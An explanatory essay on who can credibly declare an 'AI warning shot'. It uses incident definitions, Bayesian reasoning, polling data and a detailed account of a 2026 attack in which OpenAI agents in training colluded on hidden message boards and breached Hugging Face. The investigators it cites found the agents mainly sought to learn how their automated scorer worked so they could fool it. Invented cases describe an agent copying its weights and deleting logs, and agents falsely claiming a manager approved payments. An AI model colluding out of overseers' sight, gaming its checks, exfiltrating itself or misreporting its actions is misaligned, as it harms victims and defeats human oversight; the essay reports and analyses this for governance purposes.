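# Who can credibly declare that an AI warning shot has occurred

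## What is an AI warning shot, and what does declaring one involve?

An AI warning shot is an event involving artificial intelligence that does limited harm and gives good reason to expect far worse harm unless something changes. The phrase comes from the military, where soldiers fire a warning shot to make someone stop before shooting to hit them. The comparison is loose because AI incidents usually aren't intended as warnings. An AI agent that escapes from a test environment and damages one company's servers might qualify, if a more capable agent with the same tendencies could do far more damage.

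No body has a recognised mandate to say that a warning shot has happened. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people called the attack a warning shot before anyone outside OpenAI had examined the evidence. Anyone can call an event a warning shot, but a declaration requires a named body to state publicly that the event happened, what caused it and how serious it is.

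### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The best-known vocabulary for things going wrong with AI comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by the harm they do or could do.

| Term | Meaning | Has harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
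| Serious AI incident | An incident involving a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or similarly grave harm of the other kinds | Yes |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | Yes |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident | Not necessarily |
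| Near miss | An event that could have led to an incident but did not; the OECD counts it as a hazard | No |

The table has no row for "warning shot" because, unlike the terms listed there, it classifies events by what people can infer from them. A warning shot may therefore be an incident that did some damage or a near miss that did none. Most incidents aren't signs of a larger danger. For example, a self-driving car that dents a parked van has caused an AI incident in the OECD's sense, but people learn little about the risk of catastrophe from it.

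The nearest OECD term is "serious AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. But Perset and Aranda let hazards include flaws in a system's design or training, which can go unnoticed for years, whereas a warning shot is an event. Plausibility can also be hard to judge. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) raises the objection that a company's response team may be unable to tell whether an event could plausibly threaten national security, especially with no cyber or water-infrastructure expert on call. This is a good argument against using the test in a reporting rule, where staff need an answer within hours, but a weaker one against using it for a declaration, which can wait until experts are available.

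### The term in AI safety writing

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the first use of the term in the field to *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagined automated systems that mostly behave well but occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated corporation might make off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. Fixing the underlying problem might be expensive, and he feared that society would not manage it without a clear warning shot. He added that if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning.

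A year later Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a numerical test in *What are the most plausible AI Safety warning shot scenarios?* (2020). An event counted if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI (human extinction or something comparably final). His example was an AI that tries to take over the world but only manages to take over North Korea. He thought such events unlikely, because an AI clever enough to frighten people would usually be clever enough to wait until it could win. One commenter thought the bar was too high, since COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. The commenter expected plenty of smaller shocks, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users.

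Other definitions also depend on the audience's reaction. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) set the threshold at more than half of policy-makers wanting to stop AI development. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by raising concern, and uses "warning sign" for anything milder.

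Definitions of this sort are hard to use for declaring a warning shot, because the declarer would have to wait for opinion polls, and an event that nobody heeded would not count. The essayist Gwern made a stronger objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" and that people who promise to worry once they see one are promising to believe in a risk when something convinces them of it. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. People found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern argued that a failed attempt at something terrible will often look incompetent, and that people can read any near miss as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was overblown.

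Defining an AI warning shot by its effect on people is circular. Defining it by the evidence the event provides avoids this problem, since people can laugh at an event that gives good reason for alarm, or panic over one that doesn't. But somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is good reason for alarm.

Early writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom mostly assumed that a situation that seemed fine would become unrecoverable with little in between. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* now gives reasons to doubt that. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals might act early and clumsily. Capabilities are also uneven, so a system could overestimate its abilities and fail publicly. The post defines a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment is a gap between what an AI pursues and what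 people want from it. A later commenter used that definition to describe the Hugging Face attack.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) instead examines which events would move society to act. Its criteria include suddenness, visceral impact and a public perception that AI was the cause, but it does not treat AI's actual responsibility as critical. That may well be correct as a political forecast, but a body that declared warning shots based on public perception would lose its credibility the first time it turned out that AI had not been involved.

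### Why a visible event may still need a declarer

If everyone can see an event, it is not obvious what a declaration adds. The best-known answer comes from an argument about fire alarms.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI alignment research, drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three failed to react or report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm while watching the others, and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker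 evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that people respond to it because it creates common knowledge. Each person knows there is an alarm and knows that the others know, so they can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thought AI would never provide such a moment, because people could always dispute what the evidence meant. After the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, anyone could say that AI was advancing quickly, or that Go was easier than people had thought. He was writing about how near artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) might be, not about how dangerous a given event was. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A typical warning shot would be an AI trying to break out of a lab, while a typical fire alarm would be an AI reaching a milestone that people had agreed in advance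 to treat as a signal. Both raise much the same social problem.

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, doubted that even real alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the people surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved readily once a person in a vest told them to go. Grace concluded that alarms wake sleepers, give people an impersonal reason to get up and look around, and, in schools and dormitories, are backed by the authority of someone who will be annoyed with anyone who stays. She also thought that societies often come to take risks seriously without any single alarm, through accumulating evidence and a few people willing to risk embarrassment. For the ozone layer, the closest thing to an alarm she found was a 1976 report by the US National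 Academy of Sciences, which concluded that the evidence strongly supported ozone depletion. Smaller groups had presumably been worried for some time before the report, and national bans on the responsible chemicals seem to have followed it.

Grace is probably right that no single event has to settle everything. She also points out that people build fire alarms. She wrote that a prominent scientist announcing that AI is a problem is more like an alarm than any technical advance is, because it involves "someone else taking responsibility for the judgment of danger". The ozone report served as this kind of alarm. She cautioned that authority does not make an alarm accurate, just as a dormitory fire alarm can be set off by burnt toast.

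Suppose five governments each privately find an AI incident alarming, and each would restrict its own companies only if the others did the same. None knows what the others think, and each sees the others doing nothing. A public finding from a body they all take seriously gives them the same information at the same time, and each knows that the other four have it.

A declaration may do too little if it only convinces people that an AI disaster would be worse than they expected. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. Because the harm is equal, it cancels out when each side decides whether to race. Learning that a disaster would be worse than expected therefore changes little, and under some conditions it speeds up the race. In the model,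 a warning shot matters only if it leads to new rules that alter the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. A declaration could give governments an occasion to adopt such rules, but it could not replace them.

### The three parts of a declaration

A declaration contains three claims, and they rest on different evidence.

The factual finding covers which systems were involved, when the event happened and what damage it did. It draws on server logs, network records, damaged machines and witnesses' memories. When the event has an outside victim, the victim holds much of this evidence, and an ordinary security firm or police unit can often establish the facts without examining an AI model.

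The causal finding covers whether and how the AI system's behaviour caused the event. The same damage could result from a person ordering it, an engineer leaving a system open, or an agent pursuing its task past a limit it had understood, and these causes often combine. To tell them apart, investigators need the agent's instructions and permissions, and the transcript, which is the record of its reasoning and actions. Ideally, they can also rerun the situation on the model itself with one thing changed. This work suits a technical body with verification access, meaning the ability to examine records, models, systems and staff instead of relying on a company's account.

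The warning judgement covers what the event implies about future danger. Most of the evidence for it lies outside the event, because it depends on whether other models behave the same way, whether the behaviour fades or grows as models become more capable, and whether a stronger system would have got past the safeguard that stopped this one. People also have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before they sound an alarm, and that part of the judgement is not a matter of evidence. The engineer who knows the transcript best has no special authority to set that threshold, and a panel with wider expertise and some claim to speak for the public would have more.

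Separating the parts lets a body publish the facts within days and spend months on the warning. Readers can also accept the facts but reject the warning. But each body can finish its own part and leave the uncomfortable part to someone else.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an intruder shuts down a regional hospital network for four days and two patients die. The attack code changed faster than a human team could easily have written it, and a security firm tells reporters that AI must have done the work. It is straightforward to establish what happened to the hospitals, but it may never be possible to establish whether AI caused it. If the attackers ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of it. A cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 posed the same difficulty, and *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists AI's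 part in it as unconfirmed. An honest declarer would publish the facts about the hospitals, mark the AI's role as unresolved, and draw no warning about AI from the event, however terrible it was. Even if AI could have carried out the attack, the evidence for that is what AI systems can do in general, and the attack doesn't add to that evidence.

In the second case, a developer's coding agent copies some of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server during a routine internal job, then deletes the log entries. The server runs out of space, the copy is useless and nobody is harmed. The factual finding depends almost entirely on the developer's own records. The causal finding decides the case. The agent may have deleted the logs to hide the copying, or because it was following an instruction to free up disk space, and investigators could test this by rerunning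 the job without that instruction. If the agent was hiding something, the warning judgement could be severe even without harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart for deciding which incidents need international attention. The flowchart escalates the theft of weights or a loss of developer control immediately, whether or not harm has followed, while reporting laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

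In the third case, forty firms each discover over six months that an AI purchasing agent has made small payments without approval, none above $200, and has told the accounts department that a manager signed off. Each firm corrects its books and takes no further action. Only someone who saw all forty firms' reports could notice that the agents run on the same model and that the false claims of approval began after the same update.

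The three-part division fits this case less well. The forty reports make up one event only if they share a cause, so investigators need a causal hypothesis before they can finish the factual finding. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many as an unsolved question. The warning judgement also depends on the total number of agents, since forty lies among a few thousand agents would be a pattern, but among fifty million they might be noise. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of such harms. They ran ten incidents through their flowchart, including the sexualised deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. That incident would have fallen below the threshold if the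 images had been assessed one at a time, but grouping them by common cause brought it over.

### Declaring, and who might do it

Declaring a warning shot is different from disclosing, investigating, attributing or regulating an event. A company can disclose an event without judging its cause or importance. Investigators gather and test evidence, but they may not publish any of it. Attributing an event means naming who or what was responsible. For a cyberattack this is usually a state or a criminal group, while for an AI event it may include a model as well as the person instructing it. Regulators impose duties and penalties, and they can act without a declaration and don't have to act on one. A declarer relies on disclosure, investigation and often attribution, then publicly judges, in its own name, that the event was a warning shot. That judgement need not bind anyone.

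Five groups could plausibly take on some of this work. AI companies hold the transcripts, the models and the staff who understand them, but they also have the most to lose if an incident is declared a warning shot. Outside investigators and academics can work independently if companies give them access, as some have given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models and has investigated incidents inside AI companies. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test those models with government backing, and international panels can weigh evidence across borders. Regulators in places such as California and the European Union receive reports that companies must file by law. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect mostly public reports from everywhere, so the people who run them might spot the forty small payments.

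## What makes a declaration believable?

Any of these groups could announce that an AI warning shot has happened, and people who hadn't seen the evidence would have to decide how far to change their minds. That should depend on how much more likely the group is to make the announcement when the danger is real than when it isn't. Expertise alone isn't enough, because an expert who would say the same thing whatever had happened gives listeners no information.

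### Six tests

Competence is the ability to reach the right answer from the evidence. The three parts of a declaration rest on different evidence, so a body may be competent to judge one part but not the others.

Outsiders can have different levels of access for verification. An outsider might read a company's summary, transcripts the company picked, or transcripts the outsider picked. With full access, the outsider could rerun the model and interview engineers without their managers in the room. Someone who sees only the company's selection can catch bad reasoning about those transcripts, but can't know whether the company left out the worst one.

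Independence means having nothing to gain or lose from the finding. A company may want an incident to look small, while a nonprofit that raises money to fight AI risk may want it to look large. An investigator who relies on the company's goodwill for future access also has a reason to be lenient, as does a government whose growth plans depend on AI.

A mandate to speak is a recognised right or duty to publish a judgement without anyone's permission. A body without one may know whether a warning shot has occurred but keep quiet, and the public can't tell whether it found nothing alarming or had signed a confidentiality agreement.

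People who can't follow a body's work can estimate its reliability from its record of being right. Nobody has such a record for AI warning shots, so candidates have to rely on their records in related work, such as testing models or investigating intrusions. Warning judgements may always be hard to score, because people who heed a warning may prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. Factual and causal findings are easier to score, since leaked documents or a later court case can contradict them.

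The last test is whether others can check the declaration. A body passes it by publishing its evidence, methods and degree of confidence, so that people who distrust it can redo the work. This can make up for weakness on other tests. A company that released its complete transcripts might deserve more belief than a neutral panel that released a one-page verdict. Full release isn't always safe, since a hacking agent's transcript may contain working attack methods and the victim's private data. In that case, the body can still show the material in confidence to experts who are inclined to disagree with its conclusion.

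### How far a declaration should move people

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, shows why these properties matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 alarming AI incidents are real warning shots. Before anyone makes a declaration, a given incident has a 10% chance of being real.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected warning shots are real. A careful inspectorate declares a warning shot in 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, which makes 80 correct declarations and 45 mistaken ones. When it declares, the chance that the warning shot is real rises from 10% to 64% (80 in 125). An excitable campaign group also declares in 80% of the real cases, but it declares in 40% of the false ones. It makes 80 correct declarations and 360 mistaken ones, so its declaration raises the chance only to 18%.

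| Declarer (illustrative) | Declares when the warning is real | Declares when it isn't | Chance it is real, after a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful inspectorate | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Excitable campaign group | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Reticent company | 30% | 2% | 63% |
| Company that gains from seeming powerful | 30% | 15% | 18% |

A body that is competent and has the access it needs to verify the evidence is more likely to declare a real warning shot and less likely to declare one by mistake. A mandate makes it more likely to speak when the case is real, and a conflict of interest can distort either likelihood. Outsiders can estimate both likelihoods from the body's track record, and if the body is open to checking, they can examine a particular declaration instead of relying on averages.

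Silence from the reticent company should barely reassure anyone, because the company usually stays silent even when a case is real. It is silent in 70% of real cases and 98% of the others, so its silence lowers the chance that a case is real only from 10% to about 7%.

Now suppose a second careful inspectorate independently examines the 125 incidents that the first declared. It would declare 64 of the 80 real ones and about 2 of the 45 mistaken ones, which raises the chance that a declared incident is real from 64% to about 97%. If it instead read the first inspectorate's report and repeated the conclusion, it would endorse all 125 and the chance would stay at 64%. Two separate organizations aren't independent in this sense if both rely on the same server logs, because doctored logs would mislead them both. When dozens of expert comments on an incident all rest on one company's blog post,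 readers should count them as one piece of evidence.

### Statements against interest

The reticent company declares few of the real warning shots, but its declarations are almost as convincing as the inspectorate's. A company that admits to a dangerous incident can lose customers and face lawsuits, so it rarely does so without cause. For the same reason, people tend to believe a shopkeeper who says that a rival's product is better.

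The argument fails if the company also gains from the admission. An announcement that an agent evaded its safeguards may both alarm regulators and impress investors, which is why critics dismiss some company disclosures as marketing. In the table, a company with this motive declares a warning shot in 15% of cases where none occurred, instead of 2%, and the chance that a declared warning shot is real drops from 63% to 18%.

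Readers can partly get around this by weighing each admission separately. An admission that doesn't flatter the company, such as "Our staff ignored the alert for three days", deserves more belief than one that does, such as "Our agent found a flaw that human experts had missed". A company might also confess to a small fault to win trust for its denial of a large one, so readers shouldn't extend the extra credit to the rest of the statement.

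The same reasoning applies outside companies. People are more persuasive when their conclusion goes against their known views, as when a campaigner against AI risk investigates a frightening incident and calls it ordinary, or a well-known sceptic calls it a warning shot.

### Cheap talk

Companies usually describe how serious an incident was, rather than only declaring it or staying silent. An economic model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information such a description can convey despite a conflict of interest. In the model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" when the choice of message has no direct effect on either party and nobody can check whether the message is true.

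Suppose an incident's severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants a response that matches the severity, while the company always wants one 10 points milder. If the public believed exact scores, a company with a 60-point incident would report 50. The public would learn to add 10, the company would start reporting 40, and the scores would soon mean nothing.

A coarser message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only whether severity is below or above 70. On hearing "below 70", the public responds at 35, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above 70" it responds at 85. A company with a 65-point incident would like a response of 55, which is nearer to 35, so it truthfully says "below 70". A company with an 80-point incident would like a response of 70, which is nearer to 85, so it truthfully says "above 70". Neither company has a reason to lie,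 because lying would move the response further from the one it wants.

In this version of the model, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 2 allows up to five bands. If the gap is 25 points or more, the company's messages carry no information and the public should ignore them. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages (those neither side has reason to depart from) take this banded form under much more general conditions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs errors in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

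Under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most bands if they had to choose before the sender learned the truth. A company that doesn't yet know what its next incident will be therefore stands to gain from being believable. It could agree in advance to give outsiders access, while it has nothing particular to hide.

The model assumes that the audience knows the size and direction of the company's bias, which is doubtful when the company is talking to regulators and investors at once. It also assumes that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with another family of models, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, where senders can withhold information but can't lie about it.

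Verification access brings a declaration closer to the situation in those models. If everyone knows that a company holds the transcript, and that releasing it would clear an innocent company, people will wonder why the company hasn't released it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, companies that hadn't had a real warning shot stayed silent only 20% of the time, because they usually published the transcript. Silence would then raise the chance of a real warning shot from 10% to 28%.

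### How sure a declarer should be

A body that waited for certainty would miss most warning shots, so it needs a threshold. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Declaring carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the alarm might be false. Staying silent carries an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

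p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/21, or about 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad.

F includes the harm from whatever people do in response to the alarm, such as switching off a system that hospitals rely on, and from paying less attention to the next warning. M is the harm that a declaration would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm from the whole disaster if nobody would have listened.

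Two bodies can therefore agree on the evidence but disagree about whether to declare, because mistakes would harm them differently. Suppose both put the chance that an incident is a warning shot at 10%. A safety institute for which a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should declare. A company that would bear all the harm from a false alarm, but share the harm from a disaster with everyone else, might have a threshold of 50% and stay silent. More investigation won't necessarily end this disagreement, because the two already agree on the probability. Many public arguments about whether an incident "really was" a warning shot are probably of this kind.

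A body that declares whenever the chance exceeds 5% will often be wrong, and when the chance is only just above that threshold, it will be wrong about 19 times out of 20. To outsiders, it may look just like the excitable campaign group. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the same problem with workplace alarms. Designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, but operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly.

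It helps if whoever decides whether a warning shot has occurred publishes a probability along with the verdict, such as "We think there is a 10% chance that this behaviour would be catastrophic in a stronger model." Each government can then apply its own threshold, and critics can check how accurate the probabilities are over many cases.

### Does crying wolf destroy trust?

The best evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) had participants decide over many trials whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect.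 Participants who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. That supports publishing a probability, although students in an experiment have less at stake than a minister deciding whether to halt an AI system.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. It found that a higher recent local rate significantly increased deaths and injuries (recounted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false around the time of the deadly 2011 season.

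It isn't clear how false alarms change people's responses to later warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to tornado warnings, but didn't predict what people thought the rate was. People also disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm. Surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States gave less reason to worry that false alarms make people complacent, and some research on hurricanes has found no clear effect.

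Failing to warn of a disaster can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares an evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean in 1976–77 with failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. The expected eruption at La Soufrière did not come, but people later judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn brought lasting criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet day doesn't count as a failed prediction. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open, which can limit scepticism after false alarms.

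These findings apply only loosely to AI. A tornado warning proves true or false within hours, and forecasters issue enough of them for people to learn how often they are right. AI declarations would be rare, and a warning about future models might stay unresolved for years. People might lose patience with a correct warning because the disaster hadn't come yet. A declarer could most plainly embarrass itself through errors in its factual or causal findings, so it would be sensible to demand far more than 5% confidence in those and to use the 5% threshold only for the warning judgement.

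### Whom the public trusts

A declarer can pass all six tests and still not be believed. In American surveys, respondents trust independent experts much more than governments, and usually trust governments more than AI companies.

The largest of these surveys comes from Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the Claude models. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025. AI companies ranked last among the institutions people were asked about, and Anthropic had little reason to invent that result. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported a nationally representative Gallup survey on who should test AI systems before release. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine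 whether a model was safe.

| Survey | Question | Independent experts | US government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge whether a model is safe? | Not an option | 30% | 14% (Anthropic only) |

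The remaining 56% of Verasight's respondents said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Trust in companies was also low after the Hugging Face attack. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

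None of these questions is about declaring a warning shot, and "independent experts" is a flattering label because respondents can imagine whichever experts they like, whereas a real body has funders, a director and a history of public statements. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, though university researchers and international bodies were among the more trusted sources.

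For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked another 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among the institutions listed, people preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to private firms or the US government acting alone. This suggests that many Americans would accept a joint body to judge an incident, although the question was about running AI systems.

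Trust in government also depends on who is governing. Polling by AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency changed parties, the share of people with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that the parties also differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

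A federal body could therefore do equally good work under two presidents and persuade a different half of the country each time. If a university team and a foreign institute each examined the evidence themselves and reached the same finding as the federal body, more people would hear the warning from someone they trusted. Trust in government also varies by region. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, drew on surveys covering more than 30 countries and found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

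## How did the Hugging Face attack come to be called a warning shot?

No such group of independent bodies had examined the Hugging Face attack when a headline called it a "warning shot". The headline appeared one day after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible and five weeks before investigators published what the agents had been trying to do.

### An attack with no known attacker

Some OpenAI staff saw the first signs about seven weeks before the public heard anything. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal file service in mid-May, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In late May an internal team noticed an agent doing this and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of how well models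 can break into software. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the file service and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response hadn't understood that agents were communicating. By the next day the agents had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

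Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, but guessed that it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both guesses suggested that somebody had deliberately used the agents to attack Hugging Face.

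On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the attack as a step from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led hacking. At that point it looked like a warning about what criminals could do with AI. Over the following day, the known damage hardly changed, but the agents turned out to belong to a developer that had lost control of them, so the attack now looked like a warning about developers losing control of their AI.

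OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about other suspicious activity led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI then learned that its agents were responsible. The company asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had stolen them.

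### The label arrives before the evidence

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models had carried out the attack during an internal test, for which it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and another was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths to find the solutions to the test. It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true, but the team did so three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* recounts how Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

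Fortune magazine used the phrase the next day in the title of an article, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The article quoted one person who used it, Peter Wallich, a policy expert who had worked at AISI and considered the attack "a clear warning shot". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call because nobody had intended it, no human was in the loop and it did real harm. These were reasonable grounds for alarm, but outsiders had little to go on beyond the two companies' short statements.

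People who wanted to judge the attack for themselves soon asked OpenAI for more details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the attack. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether the agents under it had drifted from its goals. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

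### How the known attack grew

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline that counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which had failed. OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day and admitted that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, also reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, had noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulated the result, which made them look less destructive.

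The next disclosure came on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, explained that agents had been collaborating for months before the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). Dalton called the attack "a watershed moment for computer security" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*). A video of the talk spread quickly, and Forlini (2026) wrote that many viewers found the details more unsettling than they had expected.

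On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published a separate one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the main message board. In less than a week these agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

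The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but it made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Although OpenAI had said in July that the agents were after the test's answers, and most people had repeated this, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task within hours of setting up the message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two investigators from METR, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that might expose them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

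This correction strengthened the case for alarm. Developers already knew that models sometimes look up answers, and can respond by hiding the answers better. But if agents put most of their effort into deceiving whatever checks their work, developers have less reason to trust any later test.

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ on the agents' motive. The technical report still says the agents were trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer.

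### Who called it a warning shot

By then OpenAI had also called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Its post explained that the incident had shown that capable agents without proper safeguards could get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. OpenAI added that other developers' models, including freely downloadable ones, would soon be as capable.

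| Date (2026) | Who | Description of the attack | Evidence available to them |
|---|---|---|---|
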